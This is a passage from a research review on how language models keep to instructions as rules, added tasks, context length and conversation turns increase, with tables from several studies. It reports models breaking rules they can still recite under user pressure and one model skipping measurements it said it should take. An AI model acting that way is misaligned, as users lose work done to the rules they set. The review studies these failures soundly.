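Kutomanov summarises these results as instruction capacity, the number of rules a model can handle before its expected accuracy falls below 95%. Under the easiest conditions, with a short text and few replacements, GPT-4o mini starts at 18.8 logits. It needs about five to get 95% of replacements right across tasks of varying difficulty, so it can lose 13.8. Each added rule reduces the total by lengthening the list and by a penalty for the rule's own place in it. These reductions reach 13.8 logits at 37 or 38 rules. When every word has to be replaced, the density of replacements already removes about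 nine logits, and the capacity falls to 18 or 19 rules.

This capacity is an index for comparing models, though no one has yet measured a second model to compare. Kutomanov explains that it is not the number of rules at which accuracy drops to 95%. The calculation adds up the place penalties of all the rules, whereas any single replacement incurs only the penalty for its own rule. Under the easiest conditions, the fitted equation gives the last rule in a list of 37 about 16 logits, which means almost certain success.

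Many of the errors also came from losing track of the text rather than the rules. In 995 of the 2,958 tasks, GPT-4o mini skipped or merged lines or stopped early, and the scoring counted every replacement after that point as wrong. Skipping, merging and stopping early were more common with longer texts and denser replacements, but for a given length and density, the number of rules made no difference.

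### A rule's place in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared how often models missed words in the first and last thirds of the list. Position made almost no difference in short lists. The advantage of early words peaked in lists of around 150 to 200 words and then shrank. Beyond 300 words, most models missed late words between 1.0 and 1.5 times as often as early ones. The researchers concluded that overloaded models stop favouring early rules and fail more evenly across the list.

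Early and late miss rates even out partly because neither can exceed 100%. If a model misses 80% of the early words, it can miss late words at most 1.25 times as often. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of all words at the highest load, 500 words, so its ratio had to be close to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, missed only 31% at that load, and it still missed late words 1.78 times as often as early ones, slightly more than at 250 words.

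Kutomanov shuffled the order of the rules between tasks to separate the effect of a rule's position from its difficulty. GPT-4o mini followed rules in the first eight positions almost equally well. Rules in positions 65 to 128 did about one logit worse than the rule in first position, so their odds of success were about a third as high. The text came after the list in the prompt, so these late rules were the closest to it, and distance from the text can't explain why the model followed them less well.

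The evidence on whether a rule's position matters in short lists is mixed. Vasileva found almost no correlation between position and compliance with up to 12 rules, whereas *Deconstructing instruction-following*, a study of five models with up to 20 rules, found that position did matter. The direction of the effect can also vary between models. Kutomanov cites an earlier test by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured early words and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. In Eliav's study, some models did better with the rules in the system prompt and others with the rules in the user's message. Putting the most important rules first is a reasonable default for a long list, but a developer would have to check that it helps the model in use.

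### Are these failures neglect?

IFScale, the tests by Harada and colleagues, and Kutomanov's task all lack a recall probe. Adding one would be simple, but it might not reveal much, because the rules are still in the prompt and a model could answer by copying them.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer may be more useful. Harada and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 goes through all five of its rules and plans how to meet each one. If a model does this and then breaks a rule, it has stated the rule during the task without being asked. DeepSeek-R1 followed all ten writing rules in 38% of responses, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. Nobody has reported how often DeepSeek-R1 had restated the rules it broke.

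Several of Vasileva's results are evidence against neglect. Each response passed or failed each rule, but it also received partial credit for coming close, so a text of 48 words scored 0.96 when the rule asked for 50. Llama 3.1 405B passed 46% of its rules but averaged 75% in partial credit. A near miss suggests that the rule guided the writing but the model didn't carry it out precisely. Asking models to plan before writing did not help them follow more rules at once. In the letter-monitoring experiments, by contrast, people who had been ignoring the plus and minus signs often began to follow them once someone drew attention to the rule.

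The words left out in IFScale look more like neglect, because the report shows no trace of an attempt to include them, but limited length is an equally plausible explanation. Required words also differ from most rules that agents receive. They apply from the start, and a model can include them anywhere in the report. The changelog rule applies only if a customer would notice the change, so the agent has to recognise when it applies while busy with something else. People had to do something similar with the plus and minus signs.

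Adding rules for words that never occur in the text would bring Kutomanov's task closer to the experiment in which people learned a rule that no trial called for. Every rule in the task currently applies to a word in the text. The extra rules would not change the replacements the model has to make.

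## A formatting rule beside a harder task

The tests with long lists of rules increase their number and keep the rest of the task the same. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) mostly used one formatting rule per prompt and added other work alongside it.

The idea comes from research on prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. A typical example is buying groceries on the way home. According to the review *How important is importance for prospective memory?*, people are more likely to forget the groceries in rush-hour traffic than on an empty road. In *Loads and loads and loads*, Meier and Zimmermann (2015) distinguish remembering that one has to do something from remembering what it is. A driver who passes the shop can often still say what they meant to buy, so the lapse resembles goal neglect.

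### One rule and a second request

Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of writing requests that each come with a rule a program can check. There were six prompts for each of 15 types of rule. Some rules banned commas or particular words, while others required all capital letters, a set number of bullet points or an exact closing phrase.

Three models first answered these prompts unchanged. Mittal then appended a second request, introduced by "Additionally, please also complete the following". This was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more school arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Including variants and repeats, the study used over 8,000 prompts. Its main measure is the drop in compliance:

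Δ = compliance with the original prompt − compliance with the added task

The table gives the share of responses that followed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
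| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, by one to about 19 percentage points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

The largest drops are the least certain. Mittal drew 270 arithmetic problems per run, enough for 90 single problems, 30 chains of three and 18 chains of five. The percentages fit those numbers, since three runs would give 54 chains of five, and 66.7% is 36 out of 54. If the problems were divided this way, the five-problem scores cover only some of the rule prompts, while the baseline covers all 90, and a harder mix of rules could account for part of the drop. The mix could also help explain why DeepSeek did better with three problems than with one.

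Bans held up much better than the rule requiring a closing phrase. With one added arithmetic problem, compliance with the closing-phrase rule fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with the ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and not at all for the others, and bans on particular words held up in all three. Mittal argues that a ban can influence every token the model writes, whereas a closing phrase must be written hundreds of tokens after the instruction, by which time the rule has lost influence.

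But each type had six prompts, so a 17-point drop amounts to a single prompt. Mittal also counts two other large drops as evidence about end-of-answer rules, though neither involved such a rule. Llama dropped 50 points on a rule requiring JSON, a structured data format, and DeepSeek dropped 44 points on a rule about the number of bullet points.

### Which part of the answer the rule covers

The rule's place in the prompt suggests a simpler explanation. One prompt asks for a rap song about Alexander the Great and says to "finish the song with" the word "Peace!", with nothing after it, then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended its song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program marked this as a failure because the whole response did not end with "Peace!", but a person might well have done the same.

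*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules by their scope (the part of the response the rule governs), target (what the rule measures there) and range (the permitted values). Another of Mittal's prompts asks for exactly three names for a dog, as bullet points. The target is bullet points and the range is three, but the scope could be the list of names or the whole response. o4-mini gave three names and then used four more list items to work through the arithmetic, so the program counted seven items.

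If models apply the rule only to the first request, they should break closing-phrase rules most often, because anything written after the song violates them. They should break bans on a particular word least often, since an arithmetic solution is unlikely to contain the word. Mittal attributes this same contrast to memory.

Mittal's reading of the failures supports the scope explanation. In 187 cases, a model completed the added task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed in the original prompt. Mittal sorted these cases into five categories. In four of the categories, which cover 169 cases, the model followed the rule in one part of its response but not in another. For example, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, and then used two commas in its arithmetic.

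In most of these failures, the model may therefore have read the rule as not applying. A few are harder to explain that way. In one case, Llama's only task was to answer a trivia question entirely in capitals, and it wrote the name of a compass stand as "Binnacle". About 95% of its letters were capitals, so it was clearly applying the rule, and this looks like a slip in carrying it out.

Compliance with the capital-letters rule also fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models when they had an arithmetic problem to solve. At least one of those prompts forbids lowercase letters in the "entire reply", so the rule almost certainly covers the arithmetic too. Scoring the answer to the first request separately would show how much of the overall drop remains.

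### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried a second prompt format, which opened with the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and the rule, then gave the added task, and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. With this format, compliance was between 90% and 100% for every model and task, often higher than with the original prompts without any added task.

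But this format left out the original writing request, so the rule no longer applied to a song and could be stated explicitly, as in "Your entire response should be in English, capital letters only". Responses with one arithmetic problem were also shorter, averaging 317 tokens compared with 624 before. Mittal didn't test the label, the new wording and the reminder separately, or run the new format without an added task. The recovery shows that models follow a clearly stated rule well when it comes with one request, but it can't show that they had forgotten the rule before.

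A further experiment did isolate the closing reminder. Each prompt asked for a short text on a neutral topic, listed one to five rules, and included zero, one or three arithmetic problems. Half of the prompts ended with a reminder. With one rule and three problems, the reminder raised compliance from 80% to 90% for DeepSeek and from 94% to 100% for o4-mini, while Llama scored 100% either way. Listing the rule separately may therefore have been enough in most cases, although this experiment left out the closing-phrase and JSON rules.

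The next table gives joint compliance, averaged over prompts with and without the reminder.

| Rules | Arithmetic problems | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 97.1% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 97.4% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 61.9% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 0 | 55% | 65% | 95% |
| 5 | 3 | 32.5% | 65% | 75% |

Across all the combinations, the reminder raised joint compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but the effect varied widely. With one arithmetic problem in the prompt, the reminder raised o4-mini's score by 25 points when there were three rules, and lowered DeepSeek's by 30 points when there were five. Mittal concludes that one general reminder is unreliable for several rules, and suggests a separate reminder for each. But each combination was run only once, on ten prompts,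 so a 30-point change is a difference of three prompts. The data are also compatible with a small, steady benefit obscured by chance.

The fall in joint compliance from one rule to five is equally hard to interpret. Without arithmetic, o4-mini followed all five rules 55% of the time, which would correspond to about 89% for each rule if failures were independent. It scored 100% with one rule, but a model with a true rate of 89% would get 20 out of 20 right about one time in ten. So it isn't clear that the extra rules made each one harder for o4-mini to follow.

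### When the task suffers instead

Adding a rule can also make a model worse at the task. Mittal reports that o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% on single problems without a formatting rule to 27% on chains of three problems with one. The number of problems also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide part of the missing comparison in *REST*. They gave o4-mini three to 12 problems from the same arithmetic collection in one prompt and asked only that it mark each answer in a standard way. It solved 93.1% of them, compared with 93.7% when given them one at a time. The number of problems alone therefore doesn't explain the 27%.

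Scoring might explain the fall in accuracy. Mittal's program took the last number in a response as the answer, so a number in a postscript or placeholder could be mistaken for it. Responses also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,000 for reasoning models in the test by Pan and colleagues. And o4-mini's accuracy rose to 54% with five problems, which would be surprising if the extra load had caused the fall.

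Single arithmetic problems offer a fairer comparison. On these, accuracy was lower with a formatting rule, by 7 points for o4-mini, 3 for DeepSeek and 11 for Llama. Trivia scores hardly changed. Multiple-choice scores fell by 6 to 10 points, but the scoring program sometimes took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, so it could misread responses written entirely in capitals.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, controlled the comparison better. They collected problems that a model had solved, then derived five rules from features of each correct answer, such as its length or method. They ran the model again with these rules in the prompt. The model's earlier answer to each problem had met every rule, so the rules can't have made that problem unsolvable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the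 mathematics problems, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. Scores fell further for most of the smaller models.

Models would fail some of these problems on any second attempt, because some of their first successes were lucky. Qi and colleagues therefore also wrote longer versions of the mathematics problems without adding rules. Six models kept 93% to 98% of their successes on these versions, and 86% to 91% with the five rules. The rules seem to have lowered each model's retention by about three to eight percentage points.

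In another test, Qi and colleagues required between one and 16 keywords in each answer. Models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems, and most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords. This is the reverse of goal neglect, since the models followed the side constraints but did worse at the main goal. Models also had higher internal attention scores for the rules when their answers were wrong. The extra attention could have caused the errors, or it could be a sign that the model was already going wrong.

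### Measuring blocks before building with them

Models can also do necessary work less well when it is one step among several. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, tested this with simulated blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In one task, it only had to estimate one block's height. In others, it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, or two towers of nearly equal height.

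All the models compared, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Newer models have long since replaced these three.

Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, because there is no need for a precise height if a block is obviously too short for the tower. Everitt and colleagues therefore calculated how well each model could have done. They took the errors it made when estimating heights was its only task, and simulated the towers it would have chosen with estimates of that quality. They then scored its actual towers on this scale:

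goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

For the two-block task, *R* is the average height of the towers the model built, *R*₀ is the average for randomly chosen blocks, and *R*\* is the average in the simulation. A score of one means the model made full use of its ability, and zero means it did no better than chance. Most models scored below one, so they were not just skipping unnecessary measurements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

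In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. This is better described as deliberately skipping a step than as goal neglect, because the prompt only offered repeated measurements as an option and the model's text records a decision to move on. It still comes close to goal neglect, since the model stated what it ought to do and didn't do it.

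Performance dropped in measuring, which comes at the start of the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the building at the end just as well as when it was their only task. If actions failed simply because they came late in a response, as Mittal's explanation of closing phrases might suggest, building should have declined more than measuring.

### Instructions or the demands of the moment

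Duncan and colleagues concluded that neglect in people depends on the total complexity of the instructions, regardless of what a given trial demands. In prospective memory, both total complexity and the demands of the trial seem to matter. Meier and Zimmermann had 153 students judge quickly whether strings of letters were words. If a word belonged to a certain category, such as animals, the students had to interrupt this task and press another key. Some used the same key each time, while others had to press "1" for the first such word, "2" for the second, and so on.

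Speeding up the word task made little difference to students with the simple instruction. Once they had noticed a word that called for a key press, they pressed the right key about 95% of the time at either speed. For students with the more complex instruction, that rate fell from 77% to 43% when the task sped up. All the students could still state their instruction afterwards.

Mittal's main experiment can't separate these two influences, because each added request gives the model both more instructions and more work. The experiment with several rules varies them separately, but the results differ by model. Adding three arithmetic problems lowered o4-mini's joint compliance by 3 points with one rule and by 22 points with five, much as it did for the students. The same addition lowered DeepSeek's joint compliance by 15 points with one rule but didn't lower it with five.

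Everitt and colleagues come closer to an answer with a check they ran on the Gemini models. They asked for each block's height in turn, within one context, and then told the model to build. Although the context was at least as long as in the full task, the models generally built better towers, with Gemini 1.5 Flash the main exception. In the 2008 letter-monitoring experiment, people likewise did better when they heard each set of instructions just before they needed it. But asking for each height separately also made accurate measurement a goal in its own right, which could instead explain the better towers.

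## A rule at the start of a long context

In most of the tests so far, the rules were close to the work they applied to. A working agent's rules usually come first in its context, and tens of thousands of tokens of files and command output can separate them from its next action. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured the effect of that distance on a single rule.

### The padded-context pilot

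Anchan and Sen's pilot study, from October 2026, used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to solve 100 word problems, each with six arithmetic operations and a whole-number answer. The system prompt, at the start of the context, told it to finish with a line containing only "ANSWER:" and the number. The problem came at the end. In between, they put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose, presented as material from earlier in the session. The prose contained no digits, so it could not supply wrong numbers.

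The model attempted the same 100 problems twice at each of five context lengths, which makes 200 calls per length.

| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The arithmetic did not get measurably worse. When Anchan and Sen compared each problem with itself across settings, the error rate was 1.1 points higher at the longest setting than at the other four, with a standard error of 1.9. The rate of missing answer lines was 22.5 points higher, with a standard error of 3.4. Of the 51 responses that lacked the line at the longest setting, 47 still had the right number.

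The point at which the problem starts is less clear. A fitted curve bends upwards at about 27,000 tokens, but Anchan and Sen say the position of the bend is loosely determined, and they tested no lengths between 32,000 and 63,000 tokens.

#### Why the same calls give two curves

Everything the model needed for the arithmetic was always in the last hundred or so tokens, so adding prose as padding only moved the rule further away. At the longest setting, a program that accepts only a correctly marked answer would therefore fail 59 of the 200 responses, while one that looks for the right number would fail 12.

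Anchan and Sen also tried a program that took the last whole number in each response. When the answer line was missing, the program sometimes picked up a remainder from the model's calculations, which produced a third curve. Anyone using only that program could have concluded that long contexts impair arithmetic.

Omitting the line and getting the number wrong were largely unrelated. At the longest setting, the model got the number wrong in 4 of the 51 responses without the line (8%) and in 8 of the 149 with it (5%), so calculation errors do not explain the omissions. The omissions were not tied to particular problems either. The model left out the line on one attempt for 33 problems and on both attempts for nine. If every attempt had the same 25.5% chance of an omission, we would expect about 38 problems with one omission and six or seven with two. This looks more like a lapse that can happen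 on any call than the model treating certain problems as exempt.

#### What the pilot leaves open

The rule is unlikely to have been cut off. Anchan and Sen had set the context window to 71,680 tokens, so the whole prompt fitted, and three quarters of the responses to the longest prompts still included the answer line.

But the pilot had no recall probe, and it saved only the last 200 characters of each response, so any mention of the rule in the model's reasoning is lost. The model may have failed to find the rule, found it but not acted on it, or taken it to belong to the earlier session that the padding imitated. The pilot used only one rule throughout, so it shows an effect of context load but doesn't test instruction load.

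The result comes from one small model at low reasoning effort, with at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Irrelevant prose also doesn't represent an agent's context well, because the agent needs much of what is in its context. Anchan and Sen's second experiment used a ledger task in which steps depended on earlier entries, and the calculations themselves got worse as the context grew.

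Anchan and Sen predict, but did not test, that repeating the rule next to the problem would flatten the curve. A 2024 test that Kutomanov describes gives this prediction some support. Models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, with rules scattered through the conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end raised per-rule compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

### Position, wording and length

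Anchan and Sen compare their result to an older finding about facts. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from a set of documents and varied the position of the relevant one. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy was highest when the relevant item came at the very beginning or the very end, and dropped noticeably in between. The comparison is awkward because the rule in the pilot came at the very beginning, which should have been a good position. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) looked for the same pattern within lists of ten rules and found no consistent effect of position.

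The wording of the problem may matter more. In many tests of long contexts, the question repeats words from the passage that answers it, so a model can find the passage by matching those words. NoLiMa, another older test, removed this overlap. All 13 models tested were advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

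An arithmetic word problem is unlikely to mention answer lines, so the pilot's model probably had no matching words to help it retrieve the rule. Nobody has tested this explanation on the pilot. If it is right, a recall probe that mentions the required format would be easier than the task. Bhandari and Duncan thought the same might be true of the questions they asked people.

A longer input can also hurt performance when the model can find what it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. The drop was similar when that information came immediately before the question.

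Anchan and Sen borrowed their padding method from this study, yet gpt-oss-20b's arithmetic held steady. The model may be less sensitive to length, or the problems may have been too easy to show the effect. The contrast within the pilot suggests that the distance to the rule mattered, but it isn't conclusive. The answer line differs from the arithmetic in more than its distance, and the padding always separated the rule from the problem, so the rule's distance and the length of the context increased together.

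*LIFBench* (2024) put its instructions at the end, after documents or lists thousands of tokens long. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), compliance in such tests still falls with context length. Moving a rule next to the work might therefore recover only part of the lost compliance.

Du and colleagues found that models performed better when told to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem. The same step could test whether the model can still access the answer-line rule from 63,000 tokens away. If it recited the rule and then followed it, the rule must have been available all along.

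The decline with length also occurs in larger models. In *Context Rot*, a report from the retrieval company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. Performance became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks, though the decline was uneven. The results show how common the problem was in mid-2025 but do not identify its cause.

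Length does not explain every failure in a long run, however. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents working with their normal context, a padded one and a compressed one. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the normal context and by 0.40 with the padded one. Padding made agents less successful overall, but their success did not decline any faster. Compressing the context steepened the decline to 0.69 per doubling. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) likewise found that the number of tokens did not predict how far models departed from a brief, though its conversations averaged at most 20,000 tokens, well short of the length at which the pilot's omissions rose sharply.

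### Fading attention

The best-known explanation for forgotten system prompts concerns attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. For each new token, the model computes weighted averages over the tokens before it. The weights in each average add up to one, so a rule shares this total with more text as the context grows. If all tokens had equal weight, a 20-token rule would receive 20% of the attention in a context of 100 tokens and about 0.03% in a context of 63,000.

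Li, Liu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, and LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted noticeably from its system prompt within eight rounds. They then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and reported the results for one of its many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have declined smoothly. They present the causal link between falling attention and drift as a hypothesis.

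Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, came closer to a causal test. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, then compared the model's internal states at each point along that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power law:

difference ∝ *t*⁻ᵅ

Here *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In the deeper layers of trained models, *α* was about 0.55 to 0.7, so the prompt's trace shrank by roughly a third each time *t* doubled. The trace faded at the same rate for two unrelated sentences as for two sentences that differed by one word.

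When Xiang boosted attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share, the trace faded much more slowly. An equally strong boost to other text had a smaller effect. Boosting attention to the prompt also improved compliance. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 31% of its long responses entirely in French without the boost and 94% with it.

Extra attention can therefore strengthen a rule, but that does not prove that a lack of attention had weakened it. The boost also had an unwanted side effect. In tests with a slightly larger model, the share of responses that talked about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. All of Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were about 2,000 tokens long, so we can only guess whether the results apply to an agent with a context thirty times as long.

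Xiang also found that attention weights are a misleading measure. Models often give large weights to tokens that carry no information about the prompt, such as the first token. Later tokens that have absorbed information from the prompt can also pass it on. A falling share of attention, as Li and colleagues measured, therefore does not by itself mean that a rule has lost its influence.

Simple dilution also fits the pilot poorly. If attention were spread equally across all tokens, the rule's share would fall to a twentieth of its earlier value as the context grew from 107 to 2,117 tokens, but the omission rate rose only from 0% to 0.5%. Between 31,641 and 63,129 tokens, the rule's share would halve, yet the omission rate quadrupled. Fading attention could produce this pattern if a rule kept working until its influence fell below some threshold. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission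 Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests such a threshold, but infers it from behaviour.

That study found that prohibitions weakened over many turns while required additions survived, but in the pilot the model omitted a required addition. The contents of the context may explain the difference. In a conversation, each response that includes a required phrase becomes an example for the next one. The pilot's calls were separate, so the model had no earlier answer lines to copy. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) varied such examples directly by editing the earlier replies in a conversation. Older Gemma and Llama models followed a rule far more often when those replies had followed it than when they had all broken it. These conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens.

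### Rules that fall due late in a long answer

A model's own output can also separate it from a rule. LongGenBench, a 2024 test, asked for answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens and attached some requirements to particular places in them. For example, a rule might require the fortieth section of a report to mention a certain event. The model has to write 39 sections before that rule applies, so the task is a fairly close counterpart to prospective memory in people.

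According to Kutomanov's summary, departures from the instructions became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens and then grew. In answers of 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24.0% of the requirements tied to a particular place in the text. But around 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition, and Qwen2-72B wrote only 66.2% of the required sections at 32,000 tokens, compared with 94.3% at 16,000. If a model stops before the fortieth section, it fails that section's requirement, but this isn't goal neglect.

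*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on assignments of up to 500 sections. In the longest, 100 sections had a special requirement, and no model delivered more than 40 of them. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200. The longer assignment seems to have disrupted their writing more generally, since the number of correct sections could still have risen if they had only missed a growing share of the rules. These two models and DeepSeek-R1, which was also tested, date from 2024 and 2025.

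### Newer models

Long-context tests of the stronger models of 2026 mostly measure task completion. *LOCA-bench* (February 2026) gives agents the same kinds of task with increasingly long descriptions of their environment. With 8,000 tokens of description, most models completed over 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. From about 32,000 tokens, the leading commercial models became clearly more accurate than the open ones, and in the longer settings they were two to three times as accurate. The stronger agents also fetched far more information with their tools, so some of the gap may come from how thoroughly each agent searched.

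*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on contexts of at least 128,000 tokens, twice the longest context in the pilot. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but scores fell steeply for all of them as the tasks became harder. At these lengths, a long context alone evidently hinders models less than a long context combined with a difficult task.

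Neither benchmark measures whether a model keeps to a standing rule while it works. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), whose models include Claude Sonnet 5, studies rules and long contexts in separate experiments. One varies the number of rules, and the other varies context length and scores false or invented answers. These models therefore have no result directly comparable to the rise in omissions from 0% to 25.5%. Repeating the pilot on one of them would take about a thousand calls, and another thousand or so with the rule placed beside the problem. A recall probe on a copy of each failed session would then show whether the model could still state the rule.

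## Rules over long conversations and long runs

The padded-context pilot had no recall probe, and its irrelevant prose contained no requests. In a real conversation, the user keeps making requests, and some of them may conflict with the rules. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) studied this situation and included a recall probe.

### A research brief under pressure

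In this test, models design research projects. Each of the 38 briefs contains an objective, five to eight rules for the proposal, and three to five banned moves. In one brief, the objective is to find out whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. The study must cover at least 20 counties with a confirmed case, leave out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and not simulate how the disease spreads. The system prompt instructs the model to prefer the simplest adequate design, to refuse changes that would break a rule, and to end each answer with a checklist of the rules.

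In the single-shot condition, the model writes one proposal. In the pressure condition, the user asks for changes over four more turns, beginning with "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible", and then asks for a final version. In the neutral condition, the user writes "Continue." in those four turns. A fourth condition adds two reminders of the brief to the pressure condition. Seven models ran on every brief twice in each condition, leaving 2,116 usable runs.

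After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the objective, rules and banned moves word for word. In the last of these probes, models reproduced 97.3% of the items on average.

A judge model scored each final proposal for adherence from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully and explicitly respects every rule, and a 3 means it breaks none but stretches one or handles it ambiguously. Kruthof counts a pressure run as "knows but violates" if the last probe was at least 80% accurate and the adherence score was below 4, so a run can count even if its proposal only stretches one rule. The table shows these rates under two judges and the change in average adherence from single-shot to pressure.

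| Model | Rate, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate, judged by GPT-5.4 | Change in adherence (Opus) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | −0.70 |

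Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures are corrected because a length limit cut off 62 of its 76 final probe answers in the pressure runs, so it seemed to have forgotten some rules. When Kruthof repeated the probes with a higher limit, every run passed the 80% mark. Gemini's rate rose from 18.4% to 25.0% under Opus and from 53.9% to 80.3% under GPT-5.4.

#### How much the pressure adds

These rates overstate the effect of pressure, because models also stretched rules in single-shot proposals, where the user hadn't asked for any changes. Under the Opus judge, average adherence was 3.77 for single-shot proposals and 3.45 for those made under pressure. Under the stricter GPT-5.4 judge, it was 3.24 and 2.90. Kruthof also reports how many runs scored below three. If nearly all of those scored two, the share of proposals scoring below four was about 22% without pressure and 50% with it according to Opus, and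 about 72% and 83% according to GPT-5.4.

Most of the failures were also mild. The Opus judge gave 91% of the "knows but violates" runs a score of three, which means a stretched rule. Human raters were harsher, and found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single-shot proposals and 15 of 41 written under pressure, so the judge models alone do not explain the effect of pressure.

The extra turns did no measurable harm by themselves. Adherence in the pressure runs was 0.33 points lower than in the neutral runs and 0.32 points lower than in the single-shot runs, so four turns of "Continue." barely changed it. The timing of the drop under pressure is also evidence against gradual forgetting, because most of the drop came with the first request for novelty. The share of Flash-Lite's proposals scoring below four rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth.

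The study varies the number of turns and the pressure but hardly varies instruction load. It uses five to eight rules, and within that range the number of rules had no detectable effect. Context load was also low, with the longest conversation filling only 6.3% of the model's context window. The failures meet one condition for goal neglect, that the model can state the rule, but the study does not show whether they become more common as load grows.

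Kruthof also cautions that passing this probe with the brief still in context does not show how much the rules influenced the writing. A model might favour the latest request over the older rules, agree too readily with the user, or aim for an impressive proposal, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

#### A wrong number in every checklist

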